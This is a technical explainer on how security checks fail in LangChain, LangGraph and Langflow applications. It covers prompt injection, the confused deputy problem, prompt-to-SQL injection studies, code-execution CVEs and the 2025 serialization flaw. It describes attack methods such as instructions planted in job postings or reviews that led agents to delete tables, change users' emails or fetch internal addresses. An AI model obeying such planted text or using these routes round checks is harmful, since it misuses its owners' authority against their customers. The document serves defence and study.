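# Security Weaknesses in LangChain-Style LLM Applications: How Checks Fail Across Components

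## How a chained LLM application works and where its checks sit

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. Most products built on one also search documents, query databases, send mail or pay out money, so developers connect the model to ordinary software. LangChain, LangGraph and Langflow are frameworks for making these connections. Applications built with them pass data through a series of components, with security checks at particular points. Many of the known weaknesses lie between components. A check inspects data at one point, but the harmful data enters at another, and the component that acts on it performs no check of its own.

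Harrison Chase released LangChain, an open-source project, in October 2022. It supplies ready-made components and a common interface to models from different companies. LangGraph comes from the company Chase later founded. LangChain's *LangGraph overview* describes it as a low-level system for running agents that work for a long time and keep state. A developer lays out the application as a graph in which some steps are ordinary code and a model decides others. LangChain builds its own agents on top of LangGraph, so a flaw in LangGraph can affect applications whose developers never chose to use it. Langflow is a separate open-source project with a visual editor. The user drags components onto a canvas and connects them, and Langflow runs the result as a service that other programs can call.

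### The components

A chain is a sequence of components in which the output of each becomes the input of the next. The sequence is either fixed in advance or chosen by the model.

A chained LLM application usually begins with a prompt template, a text with gaps that the application fills in for each request. Typically the developer writes a system message containing standing instructions for the model and leaves a gap in a second message for the user's words. According to LangChain's *Prompt Templates*, templates help to "translate user input and parameters into instructions for a language model". Whatever fills the gap reaches the model together with the developer's instructions. Each message is labelled with its role, but nothing forces the model to obey messages with one label over those with another.

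An output parser converts the model's text into data that code can use, such as a record with named fields. One of the parsers described in LangChain's *Output parsers* sends any output it cannot parse to a model for repair, so a parser may itself rely on a model. For models that support tool calling, LangChain recommends using that instead, so that the model returns a structured request directly.

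A tool is a function the model can call, such as a database query, a web request or a payment. The model only supplies the tool's name and argument values, and application code runs the function. As LangChain's *Tools* explains, the model gets the tool's purpose from the function's written description, and the declared argument types become a schema, which lists each argument's name and the kind of value it takes. A tool can also receive values that the model neither sees nor chooses. In one example there, a function that reports an account balance gets the user's ID from the application. In another, a lookup function takes the user ID as an ordinary argument, which the model fills in from the conversation. The two look similar in code, but in the second, anyone who can influence the model can influence whose record the function fetches.

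In LangChain, a retriever returns documents in answer to a free-form query. It usually searches a store of texts that have been cut into pieces and indexed by meaning, and the application adds the best matches to the prompt. LangChain distinguishes two kinds of memory. Short-term memory is the message history of one conversation, which the checkpointer saves after each step so that a run can resume. Long-term memory holds information across conversations, such as a user's preferences. The diagrams in LangChain's *Component architecture* show the user's question, the retrieved documents and the tool results all feeding into the same chat model.

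### The agent loop

In a simple chain the developer fixes the order of the steps, whereas in an agent the model chooses the next step, usually a tool call, and reads the result before choosing again. According to LangChain's *create_agent* reference, the application sends the model the system message and the messages so far. If the response contains tool calls, the application runs them, appends the results to the message list and calls the model again. The cycle ends when a response contains no tool calls. Unless the developer sets another limit, LangChain lets the cycle run for up to 9,999 steps.

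LangChain's *Agents* gives a small example in which a user asks which wireless headphones are most popular and whether they are in stock. The model calls a search tool, finds a product name in the results, and passes that name to an inventory tool. The name comes from the search results rather than the user, so an outside source determines the argument of the second call. This is harmless with headphones, and using the results of one call in the next is also why agents are useful.

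### A refund, step by step

An online shop might have a support assistant that reads a customer's email, looks up the order in a database and can issue a refund. A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a source the application does not control into a part that acts on it. The model's output counts as such a source here because the model has read text from outside the shop.

1. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The application matches the sender to a customer account, and the prompt template places the email below the shop's instructions. This is a trust boundary: an outsider's words enter the model.
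2. The retriever adds passages from the shop's refund policy. If only staff can edit that collection, there is no boundary here. If it also holds product reviews or old support tickets, there is one, since customers wrote part of what the model now reads.
3. The model asks for the order-lookup tool and supplies an order number. Trust boundary: a value that the model chose after reading the email goes into a database query.
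4. The database returns the item, the price, the delivery date and a delivery note that somebody typed at checkout. Trust boundary: the shop owns the database but did not write the note, and the whole record joins the model's message list.
5. The model asks for the refund tool and supplies an order number and an amount. Trust boundary: both values reach the payment system, which acts with the shop's authority.
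6. The model writes a reply and the application mails it. Trust boundary: text that the email, the passages and the order record have all shaped goes out under the shop's name.
7. The checkpointer saves the state of the run. To do so it serializes the state, turning program objects into storable data, and when the customer writes again it deserializes that data, rebuilding the objects. Trust boundary: the outsider's text comes back, this time from the shop's own storage. The LangGraph flaws disclosed in 2026 concern this step.

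The ordered record of the run, with each model call, tool call, argument and result, is its trace.

The model takes in outside text at up to four points: the email, the retrieved passages, the order record, and the saved conversation. Most people would call only the email "input". At three points, the model's output triggers an action.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though it comes from someone not entitled to give one. It is direct when the application's user supplies it, and indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or tool result. An instruction hidden in the customer's email would be direct because the customer is the assistant's user, while the same instruction in the delivery note would be indirect. The label depends on the application. For an assistant that sorts an employee's inbox, every incoming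 email is a third-party document, so an injection in one is indirect.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, trace the problem to these systems' use of natural language as data, instruction, policy and evidence all at once. They write that delimiters and system prompts help but don't create a hard separation between these roles. They also distinguish injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to violate its safety policies. This distinction is useful for the refund assistant because its job is to issue refunds, so following an injected instruction to issue one need not violate any safety policy.

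The harm comes from the authority behind the refund tool. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority gets it to misuse that authority. Norman Hardy named the problem in 1988, with a story about a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file for its debugging output, and one user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

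The compiler worked as designed, but the user supplied the file name, the compiler supplied the permission, and the operating system checked only the permission. In the shop, the amount and the order number may come from whoever wrote the text the model has read, while the permission to pay comes from the shop. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call the confused deputy the most dangerous pattern in agents that use tools. They propose tracking, for every action, who authorized it and which untrusted content influenced it. An ordinary message list does only part of this, since it keeps the order record and the refund request but doesn't record whose authority the request rests on.

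### What each control can inspect

A control is a check or limit meant to stop an unwanted action. Guardrails are controls that inspect the text going into or out of a model and block or alter it. LangChain's *Guardrails* implements them as middleware, code that the framework runs before the agent starts, around model and tool calls, and after the agent finishes. The point at which a control runs determines what data it receives.

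An input filter reads the customer's email before the model does and can block known attack wording or mask a card number. It often covers less than its name suggests. The sample keyword filter that LangChain provides inspects only the first message in the conversation. The built-in filter for personal data checks only user messages unless the developer turns on checks for tool results and the model's own messages. With these settings, the delivery note reaches the model uninspected. NVIDIA offers a guardrail package for LangChain that runs its checks before and after every model call, so it can act after the order record arrives. A filter still judges only the wording, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that attackers change the script, formatting or language of a text to get past a classifier while keeping the meaning. A filter on the email also runs before the model requests a refund, so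 it cannot check that request.

The model itself has far more information when deciding whether to refuse. By the time it proposes a refund, it has read the shop's instructions, the email, the policy passages and the order record, but it cannot verify who wrote them. It also cannot see values that the application withholds, such as the user ID in the account-balance example. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang classify safety training and careful prompting as statistical defences, which make bad behaviour rarer but cannot rule it out.

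The argument schema checks the form of a call. For the refund tool, it would require an order number in the right format and a numerical amount, perhaps below a fixed ceiling. A refund of 900 euros on a 90-euro lamp can pass, and so can another customer's order number, because the schema isn't connected to the order table. OpenAI's guidance for agent developers also lists tool guardrails, which check the arguments or result of a tool call. A developer could write one that consults the order table.

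Tool permissions work by capability gating, which means deciding in advance which tools an agent may call. In a LangChain sample, administrators get every tool, editors get all but the one that deletes data, and viewers, including users with no stated role, get only tools for reading. Such a rule is based on the user's role and the names of the tools. It could prevent the support assistant from calling a tool that deletes customer accounts. But the assistant still needs the refund tool, and gating does not distinguish justified refunds from unjustified ones.

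With human approval, a person reviews the payment before it goes through. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a setup in which the run pauses and the reviewer receives the tool's name, the proposed arguments and a short description. The reviewer can approve, edit or reject the call, or answer in the tool's place. For the lamp, the arguments are an order number and a sum. The default request includes neither the email nor the order record, so a reviewer who wants to check the sum has to look it up. Someone who approves a hundred ordinary refunds a day may stop checking.

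Developers can limit which calls a reviewer sees with a rule on argument values. For example, refunds above 50 euros might pause for review while smaller ones go through without it. The framework evaluates the rule again when the run resumes, and if the rule no longer requires review for that call, the tool runs even though the reviewer rejected it. LangChain therefore tells developers to write rules that always give the same result for the same call. Its examples also treat reading data as a safe operation and let a data-reading tool run without approval. Reading doesn't change the database, but in the refund case it puts the delivery note in the model's input.

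An output filter checks the reply before the customer sees it. It can catch another customer's address or a promise the shop would not keep. When a reply is streamed in pieces, LangChain's personal-data filter, if enabled for output, holds back the last 128 characters to catch matches split across two pieces, but the start of a longer match can still get out. The greater limitation is that the output check runs after the agent has acted. The sample safety check for finished answers passes only the agent's last message to a second model, and by then the payment system has sent the money.

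### Least privilege and complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, sets out two principles for judging such an arrangement.

Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should have only the authority the job requires. In the shop, the lookup tool would use a database account that can read orders but not change anything, and it would return only the fields a refund decision needs, which might well exclude the delivery note. This limits the damage a fooled model can do but cannot eliminate it, because an assistant with the authority to issue proper refunds can also issue improper ones.

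Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, since the authority may have changed. The refund assistant can have all six controls and still break this rule. The filters check wording, the schema checks form, the permissions were set before the email arrived, and the reviewer may never be asked. Whether this customer is entitled to this amount for this order is a separate question. Per-call authorization means answering it for each proposed call, using the actual argument values.

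Writing about language models, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang similarly argue that untrusted text may supply evidence or a draft plan, but application logic should decide whether the requested action is within scope. They prefer such deterministic controls wherever a developer can state the security property outside the model. They also consider it a central research challenge that individually safe components can interact unsafely when a model chains them.

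Publicly disclosed software flaws usually receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, made up of a year and a serial number, so that people can refer to each flaw unambiguously. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, and scores of 9 and above count as critical.

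## Chains that run SQL or code written by the model

In the refund example, a developer wrote the order lookup and the model supplied only the order number. In many applications, a user asks a question in plain language and the model writes the whole SQL database query, or a short program, to answer it. The chain then runs that code with the application's rights, even though the user may have no database account. This makes the application a confused deputy for anyone who can influence what the model writes.

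*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, a 2023 preprint by Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, describes how LangChain's early SQL chain worked. LangChain filled a prompt template with the user's question and the names of the tables and columns, and the model replied with a query. LangChain extracted the query and ran it without checking whether the user was allowed to see or change the data involved. It then added the resulting rows to the prompt and called the model again for an answer in ordinary language. The chain ran one query per question, while LangChain's SQL agent could run several, reading each result before writing the next query.

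*Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, a 2023 report from NVIDIA's red team, found that three LangChain components relied on the prompt template to keep the model to its task. One component ran SQL, one called web services and one did arithmetic. NVIDIA advised developers to treat everything a model writes as controlled by anyone who has put text into its prompt.

### Why a filter on the user's text is not enough

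In ordinary SQL injection, a developer has written a query that includes user input, and the attacker types characters into a web form that the database reads as part of the command. Developers prevent this by escaping those characters or by sending the value separately from the command (a parameterized query). *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) explains that escaping works because SQL has a well-defined parser, whereas a language model has no clear separation between code and data. Escaping also doesn't apply in these chains because the model writes the complete statement, so the user's text isn't inserted into a query the developer wrote.

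A filter that looks for hostile wording can miss a harmful request that is worded like a harmless one. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe a publicly reported case in which a chatbot looked up order numbers from people's messages. The lookup never checked whether the order belonged to the person asking, the numbers were predictable, and nothing limited the number of requests. An outsider obtained other customers' email and delivery addresses. A filter would have needed to know who owned each order to recognize the problem.

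A filter on the user's message also misses text that other people have stored in the database, like the delivery note in the refund example.

### Prompt-to-SQL injection

Pedro and colleagues coined the term prompt-to-SQL injection for text that leads a model to write a harmful query, which the application then runs. *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) extended the study for the software engineering conference ICSE. The test application was a job marketplace with a chatbot, a table of users and a table of job postings. The chatbot's database connection could read and change everything, so the model was the only safeguard. The attacker had a web browser but didn't know the code or the tables. The researchers ran each attack 20 times on GPT-3.5.

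LangChain's default template instructed the model to use only the listed tables and request only the columns it needed, but had no rule against changing data or reading other users' records. With that template, the chatbot deleted a table, altered records and listed users' personal details on request, in every run. The researchers then added two rules to the prompt, one against changing data and one limiting answers to the logged-in user's data. These rules stopped the simplest attempts, but more elaborate requests bypassed both every time. The researchers know of no way to write such a prompt that is provably secure against all inputs.

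In two further, indirect attacks, the attacker placed text in a job posting that took effect when somebody else asked about jobs. The first made the chatbot give a false answer in every run with the chain and in 60% of runs with the agent. The second made the agent change another user's email address, which could let the attacker take over the account through password recovery, and then answer the original question normally. The second attack needs two queries, so it cannot work on the chain, which runs only one.

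The researchers repeated the attacks on seven models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. Guanaco and Tulu made too many mistakes to test as agents, but attacks succeeded wherever these models worked stably as chains. All the attacks worked on the other five, except that the email attack only partly worked on PaLM 2 and Llama 2, which changed the email address but then either revealed the change in their answer or got stuck in a loop. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate. The researchers could not reproduce the email attack on it in the 2023 preprint but did in the 2025 version, so the earlier failure was weak evidence that GPT-4 was safe.

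Two outside analysts then attacked five open-source applications, with up to three hours each per application, and found working attacks on all five. Some attacks failed because Dataherald's code blocked write queries, and the email attack was impossible on Na2SQL because it ran exactly one query per question.

It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. In *Words Become SQL*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) write that public reports of customer databases destroyed this way remain rare. They suggest that this is because disclosure is limited and such systems are new, but reports would also be rare if few people had tried.

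### Newer models and a guardrail product

The models in that study are now old. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested seven more in April 2026. Their paper covers eight classic web flaws that attackers can reach through a model. They argue that the model usually passes the attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output, rather than creating the flaw itself. Their experiment covers only server-side request forgery, not SQL. In this kind of attack, the attacker gets a server to send a request to an address the attacker cannot reach. They built a concert-ticket assistant with one tool, which fetched any web address the model gave it. The assistant's server also had an administrative interface that accepted requests only from the server itself.

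They tried four direct attacks, ten times each per model, with no restrictions in the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B carried out all four every time. Qwen3 Coder and DeepSeek R1 carried out each attack in seven to ten trials. Gemini 3 Pro Preview carried out one attack in all ten trials, another in seven, and the other two in none. GPT-oss 120B's results also varied considerably from attack to attack. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. The ten trials ran in a single conversation, so they were not independent. For example, Claude's refusals grew shorter as the request was repeated.

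The researchers then wrote a list of permitted addresses into the prompt, which stopped every direct attack on every model. They also planted instructions in a concert review for the assistant to read. With the list in place, this indirect attack failed on six models but succeeded on Llama in all ten trials, up from six without the list. They had tailored the planted text to the restriction, which may explain the increase. The list did not protect Llama because it was only text in the prompt, and the application did not enforce it.

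On SQL, the paper reports only that techniques similar to those of Pedro and colleagues no longer worked on the newer models. The researchers did not try to improve the prompts, so this shows that simple old attacks fail but gives little evidence of what a determined attacker could do. They also looked at the checks in one guardrail product, Guardrails AI, and most did not apply to the flaws in their paper. The exception was a check that excludes chosen elements from SQL queries. They think it could help but give no measurements.

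### Controls on the query

Pedro and colleagues proposed five defences across the two versions of their study. Three of them limit the query itself, regardless of what text led to it.

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only database role | Changes to data through the chatbot's connection | Reading any row in the tables the role can read |
| Query checking | Statements outside a permitted set, such as anything but reads | Reading other users' rows; statements the checker misjudges |
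| Query rewriting | Reading other users' rows in tables the developer has listed | Changes to data; tables missing from the list |
| Preloading the user's data into the prompt | The need for many queries | Questions that need more data than fits in the prompt |
| A second model that inspects query results | Planted instructions it recognizes | Planted instructions it misses; queries that have already run |

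A read-only role applies least privilege to the chatbot's database account. The developer opens one connection with this account for the chatbot and another for the rest of the application. The database enforces the limit, so it holds however the model came to write the query. The 2025 version replaced roles with query checking only because roles are a database feature and the researchers were building extensions to LangChain. They still advise developers to limit the account's privileges.

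Query checking does a similar job inside the application. A parser reads the model's query and rejects anything not on the permitted list. This check took 0.7 milliseconds on average. It can be more selective than a role, but it has to interpret each query as the database would. Pedro and colleagues mention published vulnerabilities that let attackers get around supposedly read-only tools. It therefore makes sense to use a checker alongside a read-only role rather than instead of one.

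A restricted view can keep one customer from reading another's data, which neither of these controls does. A view is a stored query that behaves like a table, and a developer can define one that contains only the current user's rows. This works if the chatbot's account cannot read the underlying table. Query rewriting achieves the same result in the application by replacing each sensitive table in the model's query with a subquery for the logged-in user's rows. The preprint says that database permissions apply only to whole tables, but PostgreSQL, the database it used, has supported row-level rules since 2016.

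Rewriting works where the prompt rule failed because the application adds the user's ID after the model has finished writing. Under the prompt rule, the ID was part of the text the model interpreted, so an attacker could get the model to use a different one.

None of these controls stops the false answer about jobs. The user is allowed to read the job posting, so a read-only query limited to permitted rows still delivers the planted text to the model. Only the second model, which inspects the results before the main model reads them, addresses this attack. It caught 99.55% of 1,120 malicious prompts, missing about five, and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. But the researchers built the malicious set by adding machine-generated prompts to those of their analysts, so the test does not measure how well this guard would do against someone writing specifically to defeat it. They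 describe it as a partial mitigation because the guard is also a language model that reads the attacker's text.

A more restrictive option is to have developers write the SQL queries and let the model only pick one and fill in the values, as in the refund assistant. This is the first recommendation in the 2025 study. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* objects that developers would have to predict all the data future tasks will need. The objection is fair for an analyst exploring sales figures, but much weaker for a support chatbot that answers the same few questions about orders.

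NVIDIA proposed an even stricter rule, under which each call runs with the lowest privileges held by anyone whose text is in the prompt. Taken literally, this rule would stop the refund assistant from paying anyone once it had read a stranger's delivery note.

By November 2026 much of this was standard advice. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, recommends parameterized queries, read-only execution and a check on each query after the model writes it. Jiang and Xiao (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, point out that systems earn their high scores on the usual benchmarks under the assumption that the database runs every generated query without further constraints. A high score therefore doesn't show that a system can work within a restricted account.

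### Programs instead of queries

A general-purpose program is harder to contain than a query. Databases have their own accounts and permissions, but a Python program can normally do anything the process running it can do.

An early example is LangChain's LLMMathChain, which turned a mathematical question into Python code and ran it, so an attacker could ask for other code instead. The flaw, CVE-2023-29374, has a CVSS score of 9.8. GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) lists LangChain versions up to 0.0.131 as affected. Someone reported the problem publicly on January 30, 2023, and two more reports followed in February. NVIDIA requested a CVE at the end of March because LangChain had not yet addressed the problem. Version 0.0.141 fixed the exploit that NVIDIA had found, and LangChain later removed the affected chains from its core library. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) describes another way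 to execute code in LangChain, through a library that evaluated numerical expressions written by the model. Version 0.0.308 fixed that flaw.

PALChain also answers questions by writing and running Python. It is part of LangChain Experimental, which Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, a security research group, describes as a separate library for research and experimental purposes. CSA Singapore's *Multiple Vulnerabilities Affecting LangChain Gen AI* (2024) reports that a second flaw, CVE-2023-44467, let attackers bypass the fix for the first, CVE-2023-36258, and run code of their choice. This flaw also scored 9.8. The next fix also failed because the code that checked generated programs allowed several Python features that an attacker could use. According to GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024), version 0.0.52 of LangChain Experimental closed that gap. Python offers many routes for an attack, and a list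 of forbidden features blocks only those its writers thought of.

Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, tested a filter placed in front of PALChain. They told a LangChain agent not to access one configuration file and added a prompt-injection classifier supplied by LangChain. They then ran four queries, five times each. The classifier correctly labelled the control query, which concerned a permitted file, as safe. The other three queries were attempts to get the forbidden file. The classifier flagged one as an injection and labelled the other two safe. One of those two never succeeded, but in four of its five trials the other led the agent to write a program that read the file.

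That 80% is four runs out of five. With so few runs, the true rate for that query could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The paper doesn't name the model that wrote the code. Three queries are also too few to estimate how often the classifier misses attacks in general. But a confident "safe" label can be wrong, since the classifier gave the successful query a probability of 1 of being safe.

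The classifier judged the query before the model wrote the program that opened the file. The model had been told not to open the file, but nothing enforced that instruction when the program ran. If the program had run under an operating-system account without permission to read the file, the attempt would have failed regardless of the classifier's label. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* goes further and calls for a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the system, wherever an agent can run Python.

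## The LangChain serialization flaw of December 2025

CVE-2025-68664 was a flaw in langchain-core, the package of components that all LangChain applications share. When an application saved outside data and loaded it again, the data could come back as a working program object. The SQL and Python chains ran code from a model on purpose, but this flaw did not depend on such a feature. An application could be vulnerable even if its model had no tools.

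The security company Cyata (2025) published an account by Yarden Porat, who found the flaw. Porat reported it on December 4, 2025, and LangChain's maintainers acknowledged the report the next day. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source software flaws, lists a publication date of December 23 and a severity score of 9.3. Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of langchain-core fixed the flaw. LangChain awarded Porat $4,000, whereas its earlier bounties had been at most $125.

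The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has a second assessment that differs on one point. The score of 9.3 is based on the assumption that the harm extends beyond the vulnerable software to resources under separate control. Analysts at NIST, the agency that runs the database, assumed that it does not and scored the flaw 8.2, below the threshold for "critical". Under both assessments, an attacker can work over a network, needs no account and can expose a great deal of confidential data.

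### How data passed for an object

LangChain often has to store objects such as messages, prompt templates and model settings, or pass them between parts of a program. Its saving functions turn each object into a dictionary, Python's term for a record with named fields, and add a reserved key, `lc`, to mark it as a LangChain object. The loading functions rebuild objects from records that have this key and return other records as plain data.

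The scheme is safe only if the loader can distinguish a real LangChain object from ordinary data that happens to contain the same key. The saving functions therefore need to escape such data, marking it so that the loader treats it as plain data. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), which reproduces LangChain's advisory, LangChain's functions saved the data without escaping it, and the loader then treated it as legitimate objects.

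Porat took a long time to find this flaw because it came from a missing step in the saving functions, and Porat was looking for weaknesses in the loading functions. Porat told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the flaw was "in the serialization path, not the deserialization path". By Porat's count, it had gone unnoticed for two and a half years.

In *LangDrained*, Tokarev (2026) compares the reserved key to a badge that identifies an official LangChain object. Anyone whose data reached the saving functions could include the same key in that data. The general error is trusting data because of its form when an outsider can copy that form. Tokarev sees the same error in Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in the logging library Log4j. Log4j treated a special marker in logged text as an instruction, so anyone who could get text into a log could trigger the flaw.

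Escaping can solve this problem, as it does for ordinary SQL injection, because the saved format has exact rules.

### How model output could reach the loader

In LangChain, a model's reply is a message object with fields besides the text, such as `response_metadata`, that can contain free-form records. The advisory warns that an attacker can control such fields through prompt injection and calls this the most common route of attack.

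For example, an assistant might read a web page containing planted instructions that lead the model to produce structured data with the reserved key. This data ends up in one of the message's extra fields. The application streams its progress to the user through an older LangChain interface, which saves and reloads the message internally. The loader then finds the key and acts on the data. The developer may never have called a loading function or known that streaming used one.

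An application that loaded only its own saved data was exposed for a similar reason, because it had copied part of that data from a model, a user or a document. The loader was a confused deputy because it used the application's authority to read secrets when processing a record that an outsider had supplied. A rule against loading files from strangers would not have helped, because the application had written the file itself.

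The attack worked only if the outsider's data reached LangChain as a structured record. If a customer's email merely mentions the reserved key, LangChain saves and loads the email as text. Storing emails would therefore not by itself make the refund assistant vulnerable.

The evidence for the error in saving and loading is conclusive, but neither the advisory nor Porat measured how reliably an attacker could get a real model to produce the record the attack needs. The advisory's demonstration starts with that record already in the application's data, and Porat withheld a ready-made exploit to give security teams time to respond.

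### What an attacker could gain

Many applications keep API keys and database passwords in environment variables, settings that the operating system makes available to a program. A saved LangChain object can refer to such a secret by name instead of containing it. Under the old default, the loader looked up the name and inserted the secret's value. An attacker's record could name any environment variable, including ones unrelated to LangChain.

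The secret is now in the application's memory, but the attacker still needs a way to get it out. In the Cyata account, Porat describes two. The application might return the loaded data to the attacker, for instance through a message history that the model reads. Or the loader might create an object that immediately contacts a server. Porat found a class (the definition from which a program creates objects) that does this among those the loader accepted by default. The saved settings controlled both the server's address and a secret sent with the request, so the attacker did not need to see the application's replies.

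The loader could create objects only from classes in approved namespaces, which are named groups of code. The advisory names three, all belonging to LangChain itself, while Porat's list also includes packages for OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic models. The difference matters because the class that contacted a server was in the Amazon package. Most of the permitted classes did nothing harmful when created.

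Porat had hoped to run arbitrary code but found no way to do so through loading alone. However, the permitted classes included prompt templates, and one template format, Jinja2, can run Python code when the application fills in the template. This attack would work only if the application loaded a malicious template and then filled it in. Porat suspected that a more direct route existed but had not confirmed one.

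### The affected uses

The advisory lists twelve ways of using LangChain that made an application vulnerable. They fall into seven types.

| Type of use | What the application does | Entries in the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming | Reports events or log entries through either of two older interfaces while a chain runs | 2 |
| Message history | Uses LangChain's older component for keeping a conversation | 1 |
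| Caches | Reloads earlier model outputs from a cache in the community package | 1 |
| Stored documents | Loads untrusted documents from a vector store, document store or retriever's storage | 3 |
| Shared prompts | Downloads an untrusted prompt from LangChain Hub, a site for sharing prompts | 1 |
| Recorded runs | Evaluates untrusted past runs or loads chat messages from them | 2 |
| Direct calls | Loads untrusted data, or saves it and then loads it again | 2 |

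The newer version of the event-streaming interface was not vulnerable. Porat still advised against relying on a quick code review, because so many parts of LangChain save and load data internally, and recommended updating regardless.

Better escaping protects only those of the twelve uses in which LangChain itself saves the data, as it does in streaming. Someone who publishes a malicious prompt on LangChain Hub can write the saved form directly, including the reserved key. That prompt never passes through the victim's saving functions, so the loader has to provide the protection.

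### The fix

LangChain repaired the saving functions and made three changes to the loading functions. Each of the four addresses something that the others leave open.

The first change is to escape ordinary data that contains the reserved key. The saving functions now wrap such data in a second marker, and the loader removes the wrapper and returns the original data without creating an object. According to LangChain's *load*, only records produced by saving LangChain's own objects are now treated as objects, and everything else is treated as data. The advisory lists no existing uses that this change broke.

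An allowlist limits what the loader can create if a malicious record gets past the escaping or comes from elsewhere. By default, it now contains only classes from langchain-core, and developers can choose a shorter list. Developers' own classes no longer load unless they are named explicitly. The advisory's migration guide says that common model classes from partner packages still load without changes, but this seems to conflict with the advisory's description of the default, which excludes those packages.

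The third change stops the loader from reading secrets from environment variables unless the developer allows it. An allowlist of classes does not block a reference to a secret, because the reference is not a class. After the change, the loader stopped filling in API keys for applications that relied on it. Their developers can supply a list of the secrets an object needs, which is safer than giving the loader access to all of them.

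Finally, the loader rejects Jinja2 templates by default. The new allowlist still permits prompt templates because they belong to langchain-core, so a separate check inspects each object's settings before the loader creates the object and rejects any Jinja2 template. Developers must disable this check to load saved Jinja2 prompts, which the advisory says to do only for trusted data.

These measures don't make it safe to load a stranger's file. The allowlist restricts which classes can be loaded but not their settings. If it includes a chat model, for example, a saved record can specify the server that model sends its requests to. LangChain considers this expected behaviour, because rebuilding an object means restoring its settings. In its documentation, it tells developers to treat saved objects as "executable configuration rather than plain text".

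LangChain's advice has also become stricter. In an earlier version of *load*, LangChain described the default allowlist as safe for simple types such as messages and documents. It now describes the default as unsafe for untrusted data. It recommends avoiding such data or, failing that, permitting only message classes or a short list of classes that do nothing when created.

### What the first fix missed

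In May 2026, LangChain disclosed two remaining problems under CVE-2026-44843. OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.2. Several older parts of LangChain, including the two streaming interfaces and the message-history component, could still override the stricter default and make the loader use its broadest allowlist. Porat also reported that the new escaping let some malicious records through unchanged.

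An application was exposed to the allowlist problem only if it accepted structured data, such as JSON, from outside and did not reduce that data to a fixed, harmless form. The attacker's nested records also had to survive in the inputs or outputs of a run, and one of the affected components had to load them later. An application that converted each request to plain text before passing it to LangChain was unlikely to be exposed.

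An attacker could realistically forge part of a conversation by submitting a record that LangChain rebuilt as a message from the model, or even as a system message, and stored in the history. The model would later read it alongside the real messages. This attack requires neither a secret nor a class with side effects. Even message classes, the safest choice on the allowlist, can cause harm if an application accepts an untrusted user's claim about who wrote a message.

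The earlier change to secrets still helped because the loader no longer looked up environment variables by default. But according to the advisory, some permitted objects might read credentials on their own when created. Versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 fixed both problems. LangChain also deprecated the three older components, advising developers to stop using them.

### Three related flaws

Three other flaws also let outside data determine something the developer should have decided: which object to create, which part of an object to read, or which file to open.

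LangChain's JavaScript version used the same reserved key and also failed to escape it. OSV's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) scores this flaw 8.6. NVD's *CVE-2025-68665 Detail* lists the fixed versions as 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 for the core package, and 0.3.37 and 1.2.3 for the main package.

The JavaScript loader could create only classes in its import maps, which are lists of available code that developers can extend. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-68665* explains that LangChain therefore saw no need for another allowlist. Instead, LangChain added escaping and stopped the loader from reading environment variables by default. A missing secret now causes an error instead of letting the loader silently continue with an empty value. The new version also limits how deeply records can be nested, because extremely deep nesting could crash the program. Affected uses include LangGraph checkpoints.

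CVE-2025-65106, a template injection flaw, affected applications that let outsiders write prompt templates. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1518* (2026) explains that LangChain did not check that the placeholders in a template were simple names. An attacker could write an expression in a placeholder to access an object's internal properties and, in some cases, reach environment variables through them. A user who could only fill in the values could not exploit the flaw.

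Its score of 8.3 uses version 4 of CVSS, so it is not directly comparable with the version 3.1 scores of the serialization flaws. Versions 0.3.80 and 1.0.7 of langchain-core accept only simple names in the affected format. LangChain also restricted two other formats as a precaution, but removed the restriction on Jinja2 in version 1.1.3 because it broke legitimate templates. Developers can again use Jinja2's full features in templates they write themselves, but the loader still refuses saved Jinja2 templates by default.

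LangChain has older functions that load prompts from configuration files, which can contain either the text of a prompt or the path to another file with that text. CVE-2026-34070 arose because LangChain opened that other file without checking that it was in the intended folder. Anyone who could supply a configuration could make the application read other files on its server. *CVE-2026-34070*, an entry from Croatia's national computer emergency team (CERT.hr), gives the flaw a severity score of 7.5.

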